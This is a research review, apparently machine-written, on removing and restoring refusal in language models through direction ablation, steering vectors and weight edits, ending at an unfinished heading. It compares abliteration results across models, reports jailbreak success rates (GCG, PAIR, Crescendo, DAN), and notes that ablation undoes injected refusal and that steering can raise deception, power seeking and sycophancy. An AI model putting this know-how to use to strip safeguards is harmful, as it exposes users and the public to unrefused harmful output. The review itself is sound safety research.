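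The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. A positive number after an edit means that the newer model still refused more often than the older one.

| Pair | Before any edit | After direction-based removal | After a method that uses no refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
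| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen pair | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The middle column averages three direction-based methods (four for the small pair). It ranges from 1 point less refusal to 37 points more, but an automated search with a random element produced each edited model, and repeating the search gives a different result. Young repeated ten searches on the small pair and estimated a standard deviation of 9.2 points for a single edited model. For the difference between two edited models, the standard deviation is

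9.2 × √2 ≈ 13 points

so the effect of one method has to exceed about 26 points before it stands out from this variation. Only five of the sixteen effects in the four larger pairs did. Under the alternative assumption that the variation shrinks when refusal is near 0% or 100%, only one did, and it was in OLMo. OLMo's average of 36.9 points is the only increase after direction-based removal that holds up under both assumptions.

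The choice of method often made more difference than the age of the model. Gemma 4 31B refused 89% of the prompts before any edit. It still refused 90% after one direction-based method, but only 0.6% after the method that uses no direction. The difference between the newer and older Gemma also depended on the prompts. After direction-based removal, the newer model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on 200 requests for malicious code, but 7 points less on the other 772 prompts.

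Young allowed each method 100 attempts per model. Among the attempts that changed replies to harmless prompts by no more than a fixed amount, the study kept the one with the fewest refusals. The remaining refusals therefore depend on these limits, and someone who made more attempts or tolerated more damage might remove more of them. In 23 of the 32 searches on the larger pairs, the study found a version with fewer refusals but rejected it because it had changed the model too much.

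Tests of public modified models suggest that the limit made a difference. Young tested eight public modified versions of the same models, and four refused less than the study's best version. For the newer OLMo, which clearly resisted direction-based removal, the study's best version refused 10.8% of the prompts and a public one refused 0.7%. For the newer Qwen, the rates were 14.0% and 1.4%. These public versions had changed more in their ordinary replies, but their average capability scores stayed within a point of the originals.

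Removing more of a model's refusal can still greatly reduce its capabilities. An adjusted version of one direction-based method cut the remaining refusal in Gemma 4 31B by another 20 points, but the model's average capability score fell by 21.4 points.

### Side effects on a task with nothing to refuse

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for changes that capability benchmarks would miss. It compared two official models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, with abliterated versions made by the same third party. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate. It then predicted whether a share price would rise or fall, gave its confidence, and wrote one sentence criticising its own decision.

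The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five repeats for each of the four models, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The two original models never refused in their 10,800 decisions. Since there were no refusals to remove, any difference between an original model and its edited version is a side effect of the edit.

| Edited model minus original | Gemma | Qwen |
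|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |

In both families, the modified models predicted a rise more often, wrote longer self-criticism and used fewer words of uncertainty. The evidence is strongest for the first effect, because Fafuła registered it as a hypothesis before collecting the data. It does not depend on a rising market, since both versions of each model read identical material and the gap remained in weeks when the market fell (9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen). The other two effects are exploratory, and Fafuła chose the list of uncertainty words only after the run.

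Confidence moved in opposite directions in the two model families, though Gemma's change was tiny. This makes it hard to attribute the results to edited models simply speaking more freely, which would suggest higher confidence in both. A general loss of ability does not explain the results either, because Qwen's disposition changed even though it followed the output instructions equally well before and after the edit. The edited models were no better at predicting the market.

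The study covers one task, in Polish, and models from one modifier, whose exact method is not public. That modifier's Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded the first run and repeated it with the correct file. A downloaded model can therefore differ from the original in more than its refusals, and some published side effects may come from errors like this one.

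Fafuła also notes that the optimism could be part of a general shift toward agreeableness. That would fit the lower TruthfulQA scores of all thirteen models in the 2024 study, where an edited model was less likely to correct a false premise. Neither study tests whether the two changes have the same cause.

### Answering and answering competently

Refusal counts and compliance rates measure whether a model attempts a harmful request. They do not measure whether the attempt would work. The chance that a reply gives real help is the product of two things:

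P(useful help) = P(the model answers) × P(the answer is correct, given that it answers)

Removing refusal makes a model answer more harmful requests. It does not teach the model anything, so it has no obvious way to make the answers more accurate, and it makes them less accurate if the edit damages the model. Suppose a model starts out answering 10% of harmful requests and would get 20% right if it tried them all. It then gives useful help on 2% of requests. If an edit raises the answer rate to 80% and accuracy stays the same, useful help rises to 16%. Even an edit that made the model answer every request without damaging it would only raise useful help to 20%.

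Earlier experiments that Young reviews are consistent with this. In one, removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, while the model's score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, abliterated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their success rate depended on model size. A third experiment used models trained to refuse harmless topics, where researchers can safely check the answers. Jailbreaks got the models to answer, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. The drop may be much smaller for a weight edit, which leaves the prompt unchanged.

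Most modified models in circulation are fairly small. In the 10a Labs data, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop. Such models may answer difficult technical requests poorly. Their limited ability protects much less against fraud than against harms that require rare knowledge, because writing a convincing scam message takes little expertise. This protection also weakens whenever a developer releases a more capable open-weight model, even if nobody finds a better way to remove refusals.

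### Reliability when only one version has to work

A single attempt to remove refusal from a model is not reliable. It can leave half the refusals in place, or all of them, as one method did in Gemma 4 31B. However, one person can try several methods, test the results and publish the best version for everyone else to download. Judged by the best result for each model, removal has a strong record. In nine of the ten models in Young's later study, at least one method brought refusal below 20%, and in the exception, Gemma 2 27B, refusal fell from 88% to 27%.

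The same selection applies to capability. The claim of "little loss" is accurate for the better versions and for average benchmark scores, but wrong for some combinations of tool and model, as Yi's mathematics score shows. Fafuła's results suggest that even a version with good scores may make different judgements from the original.

A developer who steers a model toward safety can also try many settings and keep the best one, but that one version has to withstand every jailbreak.

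## Steering vectors tested on many behaviours

Steering toward safety may give weak results because of something particular to refusal, or because of activation addition in general. Researchers have built steering vectors for dozens of other behaviours, from political opinions to a preference for quick rewards, and their results help to tell these explanations apart. A vector that works on average often fails on individual prompts, and for some behaviours it fails on about half of them.

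### Measuring the effect on each prompt

Early studies of steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each prompt separately. They tested the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Qwen-1.5 14B on 40 behaviours, most of them from a collection of questions that a language model had written about personality, opinions and potentially dangerous tendencies. Each question has two answers, labelled A and B, and only one shows the behaviour.

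To build a vector, they ran the model on each training question twice, once with each answer filled in, and averaged the differences between the two activations. They randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so that the vector would not simply represent "A" or "B". They then added the vector to new questions at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its original length, and measured

propensity = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

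A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. If only the two answers are counted, the propensity is a log-odds, like the 2024 refusal metric, so 1 means a 73% chance of the behaviour and −1 means 27%. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits propensity against strength. If a question has a steerability of 2, adding the vector once could raise its propensity from −1 to 1. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely, and Tan and colleagues call the question anti-steerable.

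Because the slope combines positive and negative steering strengths, it can't show whether a behaviour is easier to suppress than to encourage, which is the most important comparison for refusal.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

For several of the 40 behaviours, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. Some behaviours, such as willingness to accept a new, neutral goal, responded fairly consistently. For others, the questions fell into two clusters that responded quite differently to the same vector.

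Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on Llama-2 7B with 36 of these behaviours. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. This count includes shifts too small to change the answer. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would be expected to move the model the wrong way on about half the questions, so the vectors at the upper end of the range were close to useless.

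Some of the variation came from the answer labels. Steering toward willingness to accept a neutral goal worked better when the wanted answer was B. For questions about whether the model knows that it is a language model, steering worked better when the wanted answer was A. When the answers were "yes" and "no", it also mattered which word was the wanted answer. These biases appeared even though the training data contained each arrangement equally often. They affect how much the vector changes the scores, unlike a model's ordinary preference for one letter, which researchers can correct by adjusting the scores.

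For many behaviours, the labels explained less than half of the variation. Ordinary conversations contain many more irrelevant details than these questions do, and someone writing a jailbreak can change those details on purpose.

Tan and colleagues found that the behaviours that were hardest to steer had not been steered at the wrong layer. The two models also had similar rankings of which behaviours were easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour, or the questions that represent it, than on the particular model.

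### Changing the surrounding instructions

A developer would have to apply one vector under many different prompts. To test whether this works, Tan and colleagues built vectors from plain prompts and applied them to prompts with an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. They also tried prompts with opposite instructions in the system prompt and the user message.

Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked on the changed ones. The rank correlation between their effects on the two sets of prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average on the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen.

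Steering vectors transferred better between settings in which the unsteered model behaved similarly. Tan and colleagues consider this a problem, because people usually want a vector to make a model do something it doesn't normally do. But the relationship is weak. The rank correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, so differences in behaviour account for roughly 7% and 21% of the variation in ranks. Braun's summary, that vectors generalise best when the model already shows the wanted behaviour, goes further than the measurements support.

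If the pattern also holds for refusal, it would be a problem for defences, because a successful jailbreak makes the unsteered model answer instead of refuse. The experiment used simple instructions and no jailbreaks, so it does not settle whether the pattern holds for refusal.

### Why the average can point the wrong way

Braun looked for properties of the training activations that predict whether a steering vector will work. One was how closely the differences between paired activations agree in direction. For each pair of answers, Δ is the activation with the behaviour minus the activation without it, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences. Braun found that behaviours with higher cosine similarity between each Δ and v had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

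An invented example in two dimensions shows the reason. Every difference in the table has a length of 5.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences that agree | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | (5, 0) | (4.3, 0) |
| Differences that disagree | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | (−5, 0) | (1, 0) |

Suppose the dot product Δ·v measures how much adding v encourages the behaviour on a prompt, where Δ is that prompt's own difference. In the top row, all three dot products are large and positive. In the bottom row they are 4, 4 and −5, so the vector helps on two prompts and makes the third worse. Doubling the vector's strength gives 8, 8 and −10, and no positive strength helps on all three prompts.

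The average effect still looks fine. Since v is the mean of the differences,

(1/n) Σ Δᵢ·v = v·v = ‖v‖²

and a squared length cannot be negative. Under this simple assumption, a mean-difference vector never has a negative average effect on its own training data, however many individual prompts it moves the wrong way. This is why average results can hide the problem. Real models do not follow the assumption exactly, and in Braun's tests some vectors for the least steerable behaviours had a slightly negative average effect on new questions.

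Disagreement also shortens the vector, because differences that point in opposite directions cancel. Braun divided the average length of the differences by the length of v. This ratio is 1 if every difference points the same way, and it grows as they disagree. In the example, it is 1.2 in the top row and 5 in the bottom row. In Llama-2, it was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and more than 4 for the least steerable. The lengths of the differences varied little within each behaviour, so Braun concludes that direction is a bigger problem than dose.

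Even a ratio of 2 is far from ideal. If the differences all have the same length, it corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees. The question format probably explains part of this. The difference includes "A minus B" in half the pairs and "B minus A" in the other half. These terms cancel in the average but make each difference point further from it.

Braun's other predictor was how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction, measured by a d′ calculated from the activations instead of from refusals. Behaviours with a high d′ were easier to steer, which fits the earlier point that a fixed shift cannot separate overlapping groups. Braun also found directions that completely separated the groups for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better steering vector exists, because the test used 1,000 activations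 in 4,096 dimensions, where some direction will separate almost any two groups of that size.

It is less clear that disagreement causes the failures. Braun built vectors from seven styles of training prompt, some with an instruction or worked examples. These additions made the differences agree much more closely, but no style steered clearly better than the others. One explanation is that the same instruction appeared in every pair, so the differences agreed because of the instruction rather than the behaviour. Vectors from different styles often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction, in which case better training prompts will not make them steerable. The evidence comes from one model with 7 billion parameters.

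### Fifty behaviours in written replies

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested how steering changes written replies, which multiple-choice questions cannot show. They steered Llama-3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score from 0 to 100 how strongly the replies showed each behaviour. They compared steering with telling the same model to adopt the behaviour.

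| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting for general tendencies but did much worse when the reply needed specific knowledge. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change how a model tends to respond but cannot supply facts that are not already active in the context. Refusal seems closer to a general tendency, so this pattern suggests that steering would work relatively well on it.

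The quality of the text suffered in either case. The average coherence score was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The score for relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. As the dose increased, the behaviour became stronger and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The averages appear to include doses that were too strong to be useful, so they probably overstate the damage at a well-chosen dose.

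Hallucination, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the easiest behaviours to increase. For hallucination, steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting. Bas and Novak consider this a safety risk because someone with access to a model's activations could use steering to make the model worse. They did not test whether steering could reduce these behaviours.

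One of Bas and Novak's results seems to conflict with Braun's. Across the 50 behaviours, the distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with steering success (r = −0.045). But distance does not measure separation, because two groups with averages far apart can still overlap if they are spread widely. Bas and Novak also measured success by the score after steering, without subtracting the score before it, so a trait that the model already showed would count as a success even if the vector did nothing. And with only 50 data points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

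### Why refusal is an easier target than most

Neither Tan and colleagues nor Braun included refusal among their behaviours, but Im and Li did. They steered Llama-2 7B toward seven behaviours using the mean difference and measured how often it chose the answer matching each behaviour on multiple-choice questions. Refusal and willingness to accept changes to its goals both reached 90%. Self-awareness reached 80%, coordination with other AI systems 74%, and the other three between 62% and 64%. Im and Li do not give the unsteered model's scores alongside these, so some of the differences between behaviours may have existed before steering.

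Refusal can be expected to do well, partly because models learn it from near-identical replies. The activations that lead to a refusal therefore plausibly have a lot in common. The refusal direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts even before chat training. Arditi and colleagues filtered their prompts, which would have made the two groups even more distinct. By comparison, choosing a small immediate reward over a larger later one may depend on different considerations in each question.

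High agreement does not guarantee control, as Liu and colleagues found in their larger models. When it helps, it helps both interventions, so it does not explain why one would work better than the other. In the bottom row of the example above, erasing the average direction would remove only the first number of each difference. The first two prompts would keep differences of 3 and −3 in the second number, which later layers could still use. Trying to remove a behaviour like that with a single direction would probably also work poorly.

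### Side effects on other safety behaviours

A vector that changes its target can change other things too. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five methods to three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They had three goals, namely to make the models answer harmful requests, to reduce hallucination and to reduce social bias. After each intervention they tested the model on all the other behaviours in a collection of 17 datasets. They summarised the side effects as

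entanglement = √( average of (score after − score before)² over the other datasets )

If one of four datasets changes by 10 points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is 5. If all four change by 2.5 points, entanglement is 2.5, so the measure gives more weight to large changes in a few datasets. It also counts improvements as side effects. For example, removing refusal made Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B less likely to distort an opinion when asked to rephrase it, which raised their entanglement.

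Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or trying to prolong the conversation, changed the most, with scores falling by as much as 76%. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2% on average. A developer who checked only capability benchmarks would have missed most of the side effects.

Side effects could differ between models in both direction and size. Steering against hallucination made Gemma-2 2B choose more left-leaning political statements and Llama-3.1 8B more right-leaning ones. Removing refusal made Llama much more likely to agree with toxic statements but had almost no such effect on Qwen. Siu and colleagues found no method that was best for every model and goal.

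They also tried conditional steering, which acts only on inputs that meet a chosen condition. It usually reduced side effects compared with unrestricted steering, but it worked poorly for bias. In one case, conditional steering against hallucination also left Llama partly compliant with harmful requests.

### Separating the operation from the behaviour

Erasing a direction removed refusals in thirteen models, while the vectors that Tan and colleagues added to steer other behaviours were unreliable. These results don't establish that erasing works better than adding, because the experiments also targeted different behaviours, and the operation, the behaviour or both could explain the difference.

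Siu and colleagues used both operations for each goal, so the effect of the operation can be partly separated from that of the goal. Two of their methods erase a direction, one of them with the correction Marshall and colleagues proposed, and the other three add a vector. They divided each method's effect on its target by the method's entanglement. The table averages these ratios over methods and models, with the range in brackets. A negative ratio means the target behaviour moved the wrong way.

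| Goal | Erasing a direction | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|
| Remove refusal | 6.8 (4.5 to 9.4) | 0.1 (−0.7 to 0.9) |
| Reduce hallucination | 0.1 (−1.0 to 1.2) | 0.4 (−0.8 to 1.7) |
| Reduce bias | 4.3 (2.0 to 6.8) | 3.3 (−0.4 to 8.7) |

Erasing was far better for removing refusal, but not for reducing hallucination, where both operations did badly. For bias, the two operations' ranges overlap almost completely. The ratios there are high mainly because the side effects were small, as no method improved the target by even 20%. If erasing were simply more reliable, it should have had an advantage for all three goals.

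The comparison is imperfect because the methods also differ in how they find the direction and in which layers and tokens they change. These choices matter a great deal. In Im and Li's tests, for instance, accuracy on refusal was 90% with a mean difference but 64% to 66% with two methods based on the direction of greatest variation. One of the two erasing methods also has no ratio for refusal in Gemma.

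The refusal result also differs from the 2024 experiments, in which subtracting the vector disabled refusal about as well as erasing it. This is probably because Siu and colleagues excluded settings that changed replies to harmless prompts too much. Subtraction changes these replies more than erasure does, so the limit probably ruled out the strengths that would have worked. Without the limit, the methods were on average at least as effective at removing refusal as they were with it, but entanglement often more than doubled. Erasure's advantage may therefore be partly that it can remove refusal while staying within such a limit.

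A cleaner test would apply both operations using the same direction, layers and tokens, and report the effect at several levels of damage. It would need to add refusal as well as remove it. Siu and colleagues used both operations only to make models refuse less, so their results don't show how well either operation makes a model refuse the harmful requests it currently answers.

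## Turning up refusal in every response: Phi-3 Mini and rank-one safety injection

Two groups have tested whether pushing a model toward refusal on every prompt makes it refuse harmful requests that it currently answers. They reached nearly opposite conclusions about how much this harms general performance. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, made Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini much harder to jailbreak, but at their stronger setting its scores on two general benchmarks fell by about half. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, reported large safety gains in nine models with almost no loss in general performance.

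### Finding a refusal feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, stands for one recognisable thing in the text. O'Brien and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features, of which 32 were active for each token. Training an autoencoder does not require prompts labelled harmful or harmless, as difference-in-means does.

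To find features involved in refusal, they gave Phi-3 Mini one plainly harmful request and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its reply. They set each feature in turn to a high value and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, some disguised as role-play or hypothetical cases. Feature 22373 raised refusal of unsafe prompts the most, from 58% to 97%, and they used it in their main experiments.

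This choice was based on how much the model refused, regardless of whether the prompts were unsafe. Turning up feature 22373 also raised refusal of safe prompts from about 6% to 65%. Turning up feature 20528 instead brought refusal to 84% on unsafe prompts and only 18% on safe ones. The main results therefore come from a feature that separated safe from unsafe prompts less well than feature 20528.

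### What clamping does to an activation

Setting a feature to a fixed value is called clamping. O'Brien and colleagues added back whatever part of the activation the autoencoder had failed to rebuild, so the clamp was the only change. If the decoder is linear, as it usually is, the new activation is

x′ = x + (c − z)·d

where z is the feature's natural value, c is the clamp value and d is the vector that the decoder assigns to the feature. With c = 10, a token on which the feature is inactive gets a push of 10, while a token on which it already stands at 8 gets a push of 2. Clamping therefore pushes hardest where the model has detected the least reason to refuse.

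Clamping gives the feature the same value on every prompt, so it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Ablation has the same effect on the refusal direction.

### Gains and losses in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues tested clamp values of 10 and 12 and compared them with a system prompt that told the model to be responsible. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | System prompt |
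|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 | 55.2 |
| MMLU score | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| GSM8K score | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

Steering made the model refuse almost all unsafe prompts, but also more of the safe ones. On the WildGuard prompts, d′, which measures how well refusals separate unsafe prompts from safe ones, fell from 1.76 without steering to 1.56 at a clamp of 10 and 1.28 at a clamp of 12. A constant push toward refusal on every prompt would have lowered the threshold for refusing without changing d′, so clamping this feature did slightly worse.

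The losses on MMLU and GSM8K are harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose answer C far more often than any other. The autoencoder itself did little harm, since passing activations through it without clamping lowered MMLU by 2.3 points and raised GSM8K by 3.2.

They also clamped a feature associated with philosophy, which should have nothing to do with safety. Clamping it could lower benchmark scores even more than clamping the refusal feature did, and the model generated a claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, so it is poor evidence that safety itself reduces capability.

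Weaker steering lowered benchmark scores much less. In Llama-3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature at 1.5 raised refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 72.8% and of safe ones from 3.1% to 6.9%. MMLU fell by 2.4 points and GSM8K rose slightly. At 2.5, the model refused 80.0% of the unsafe prompts, but its GSM8K score fell from 78.9% to 60.7%. At 3.0, the GSM8K score was 7.1%. The usable range is narrow, and a developer would have to find it separately for each model and feature.

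O'Brien and colleagues recovered most of Phi-3 Mini's lost scores by steering only when a classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe. This was an early version of the input-dependent methods that later groups developed.

### Attacks that react to the steering

The strength of the defence depended heavily on the attack. O'Brien and colleagues generated GCG suffixes against the unsteered Phi-3 Mini and then tested them on the steered one. Clamping two refusal features at 4 cut attack success from 54% to 13%, and clamping them at 6 cut it to 3%. The lower setting reduced the MMLU score by 3 points and the higher one by 7.

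PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each reply, was much harder to stop. It succeeded 91% of the time against the unsteered model and 82% of the time with feature 22373 clamped at 6. Reducing its success rate to 10% required a clamp of 12, which roughly halved the benchmark scores.

These tests differ in both the number of features and the type of attack, so they do not isolate the effect of adaptation. But PAIR could adapt to the steered model's replies, while the GCG suffixes were fixed before steering. A new GCG search against the steered model would be a fairer test of the 3% figure.

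Crescendo also adapts to the model's replies. An attacker model begins with innocent questions and works toward a harmful request over up to ten turns. Clamping reduced the average attack success rate from 55.9% to 42.7% at a clamp of 10 and 32.6% at 12. The system prompt alone reduced it to 29.4%, but the same prompt gave 71.2% in an appendix. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as a judge. Because the baselines vary this much, drops of 13 and 23 points are weak evidence that clamping helps.

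### Writing the direction into the weights

Abu Shairah and colleagues call their method Rank-One Safety Injection, or ROSI. They find a refusal direction r by difference-in-means, using 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and then edit every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α·r·w̄ᵀ

Here α sets the strength and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. The added matrix is the product of two vectors, which makes it "rank-one", and it can change what W writes only along r. For an input x, the output becomes

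W′x = Wx + α·(w̄·x)·r

The quantity w̄·x is the average of the entries in the original output Wx. The size of the push therefore varies with the input, but it does not track how much refusal the output already contains. If the average were negative, the edit would push away from refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues intend the edit as a small, consistent push, which requires the average to keep roughly the same sign and size across prompts.

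The tests covered nine models with ordinary safety training, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives percentages before and after the edit for four of them. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, classified the replies to 550 harmful requests. The harmless requests were 512 everyday instructions from Alpaca. WildJailbreak is a set of disguised harmful prompts.

| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak attack success | MMLU score |
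|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 | 45.8 → 45.3 |
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 | 61.6 → 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 | 71.8 → 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 14.8 → 1.8 | 68.0 → 67.6 |

Most of the nine models already gave safe replies to nearly all plain harmful requests, so the jailbreak results are more informative. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell in every model, often by more than half, but it remained high in some. The edited Qwen2.5 7B still answered more than a third of the disguised requests.

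Across all nine models, MMLU changed by at most 0.6 points. The largest loss on any benchmark was 4.4 points, by the smallest Qwen model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. TruthfulQA rose in every model, by 0.7 to 2.9 points, whereas erasing the direction in the 2024 study lowered it.

### Restoring refusal to uncensored models

Abu Shairah and colleagues also applied ROSI to four Dolphin models, which their developers had trained to ignore safety rules. These models refuse so rarely that comparing harmful and harmless prompts gives no clear refusal direction. The researchers therefore added a system prompt telling the model to reject harmful requests while they computed the direction, then removed the prompt before testing.

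The share of safe replies to plain harmful requests rose in all four models, for example from 50.0% to 86.0% in the 3-billion-parameter version and from 65.8% to 100% in the 8-billion one. When the researchers computed the direction without the system prompt, the edit made three of the four models less safe, which shows that a poor direction can reverse the intended effect.

After the edit, the 8-billion-parameter Dolphin gave safe replies to every plain harmful request but was still almost as easy to jailbreak. In a collection of jailbreak prompts called DAN, 82.3% succeeded against the edited model, compared with 90.3% before the edit.

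The repair also offers no protection against someone with the weights. Ablation deletes everything that a matrix writes along r, including whatever ROSI added there:

(I − r·rᵀ)·W′ = (I − r·rᵀ)·W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Ablating the edited model along the same direction gives exactly the weights that ablating the original would have given.

### Scaling a component, adding a constant and clamping

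ROSI is often described as amplifying refusal, but a true amplifier would multiply the refusal component that is already there. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested an edit of this kind:

W′ = W + α·r·rᵀ·W

If h is the original output, the new output is h + α(r·h)·r, so the component along r becomes (1 + α) times as large. Setting α = −1 gives ablation, so scaling is a more exact opposite of ablation than activation addition is. The change is large where the original output has a large component along r and close to zero where that component is tiny.

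The table reuses the invented example in which the component is 5 for a harmful prompt and 1 for a harmless one. Each dose raises the harmful prompt's component to 9.

| Intervention | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Add 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Multiply by 1.8 | 9 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Clamp at 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Scaling raises the harmful prompt as much as the other interventions do but barely moves the harmless one, which should reduce side effects on ordinary text. It does not by itself make refusals more accurate, since the prompts stay in the same order. A larger gap between them could still help if later layers add noise, because the noise would blur the two groups less.

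Scaling also has a weakness against jailbreaks. If a disguise has already lowered the harmful request's component to 1, multiplying it by 1.8 gives the same result as for the harmless prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues tried a version of scaling in Phi-3 Mini, multiplying feature 22373 instead of clamping it. Multiplying by 100 left MMLU almost unchanged but raised refusal of XSTest's safe prompts from 21.6% to 32.8%. At 500, the model refused 74.0% of the safe prompts and scored 1.8% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped producing valid answers. Refusal of unsafe XSTest prompts barely changed, from 90.5% to 91.5%. Scaling can be no more selective than the component it scales, and this feature was evidently slightly active on ordinary text, so large factors strongly amplified it there too.

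Chhabra and colleagues had more success with a Llama-2 7B model that had lost some of its safety after further training on medical text. Their edit cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4% when it used the direction from the original Llama-2 model, but only to 25% when it used the medical model's own direction from the same layer. The success rate of an attack that manipulates how the model samples its words fell from 18.4% to 10.8% without the chat format but rose slightly, from 1.4% to 2.8%, with it. This is one test of one model, and Chhabra and colleagues later developed a version that responds mainly to harmful inputs.

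### Weakly aligned models and the effect of a stronger push

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), who also compared side effects across 17 datasets, steered weakly aligned models toward refusal in *COSMIC*. Their method chooses a direction without looking at the model's replies. They add each candidate direction to harmless prompts and measure how closely the resulting activations resemble those of harmful prompts. They also erase it from harmful prompts and measure the resemblance to harmless ones. They then pick the direction with the highest sum of the two similarities. This gives adding refusal the same weight as removing it, whereas the 2024 procedure picked the direction that best removed refusal.

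They tested five models that readily answered harmful requests. Three were chat models from which they had first removed refusal, and two were uncensored versions that other people had published. They steered with the formula from Marshall and colleagues, which can be written as

x′ = x − r(r·x) + (m + α·g)·r

where m is the average component on harmless prompts and g is the distance from there to the average on harmful prompts. At α = 1, every prompt receives the average harmful component, so in effect this is a clamp.

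At that strength, attack success fell by 10 to 20%, and the models refused few additional harmless Alpaca prompts. The edit gave every prompt the same component along r, so the models must have used other information to refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. That information could lie along other directions, or later layers could recompute it.

Stronger steering was not reliably safer. At strengths of 2 and 3, Gemma-2 9B answered more harmful requests than it had without steering. One of the uncensored Llama models was safer at a strength of 1 but returned to its original safety level at 2. Siu and colleagues suggest that refusal does not follow a simple linear rule in such models, or that difference-in-means finds the wrong direction in them. Strong steering may also push the activations so far outside their normal range that the direction no longer has its usual effect.

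### Why the results disagree

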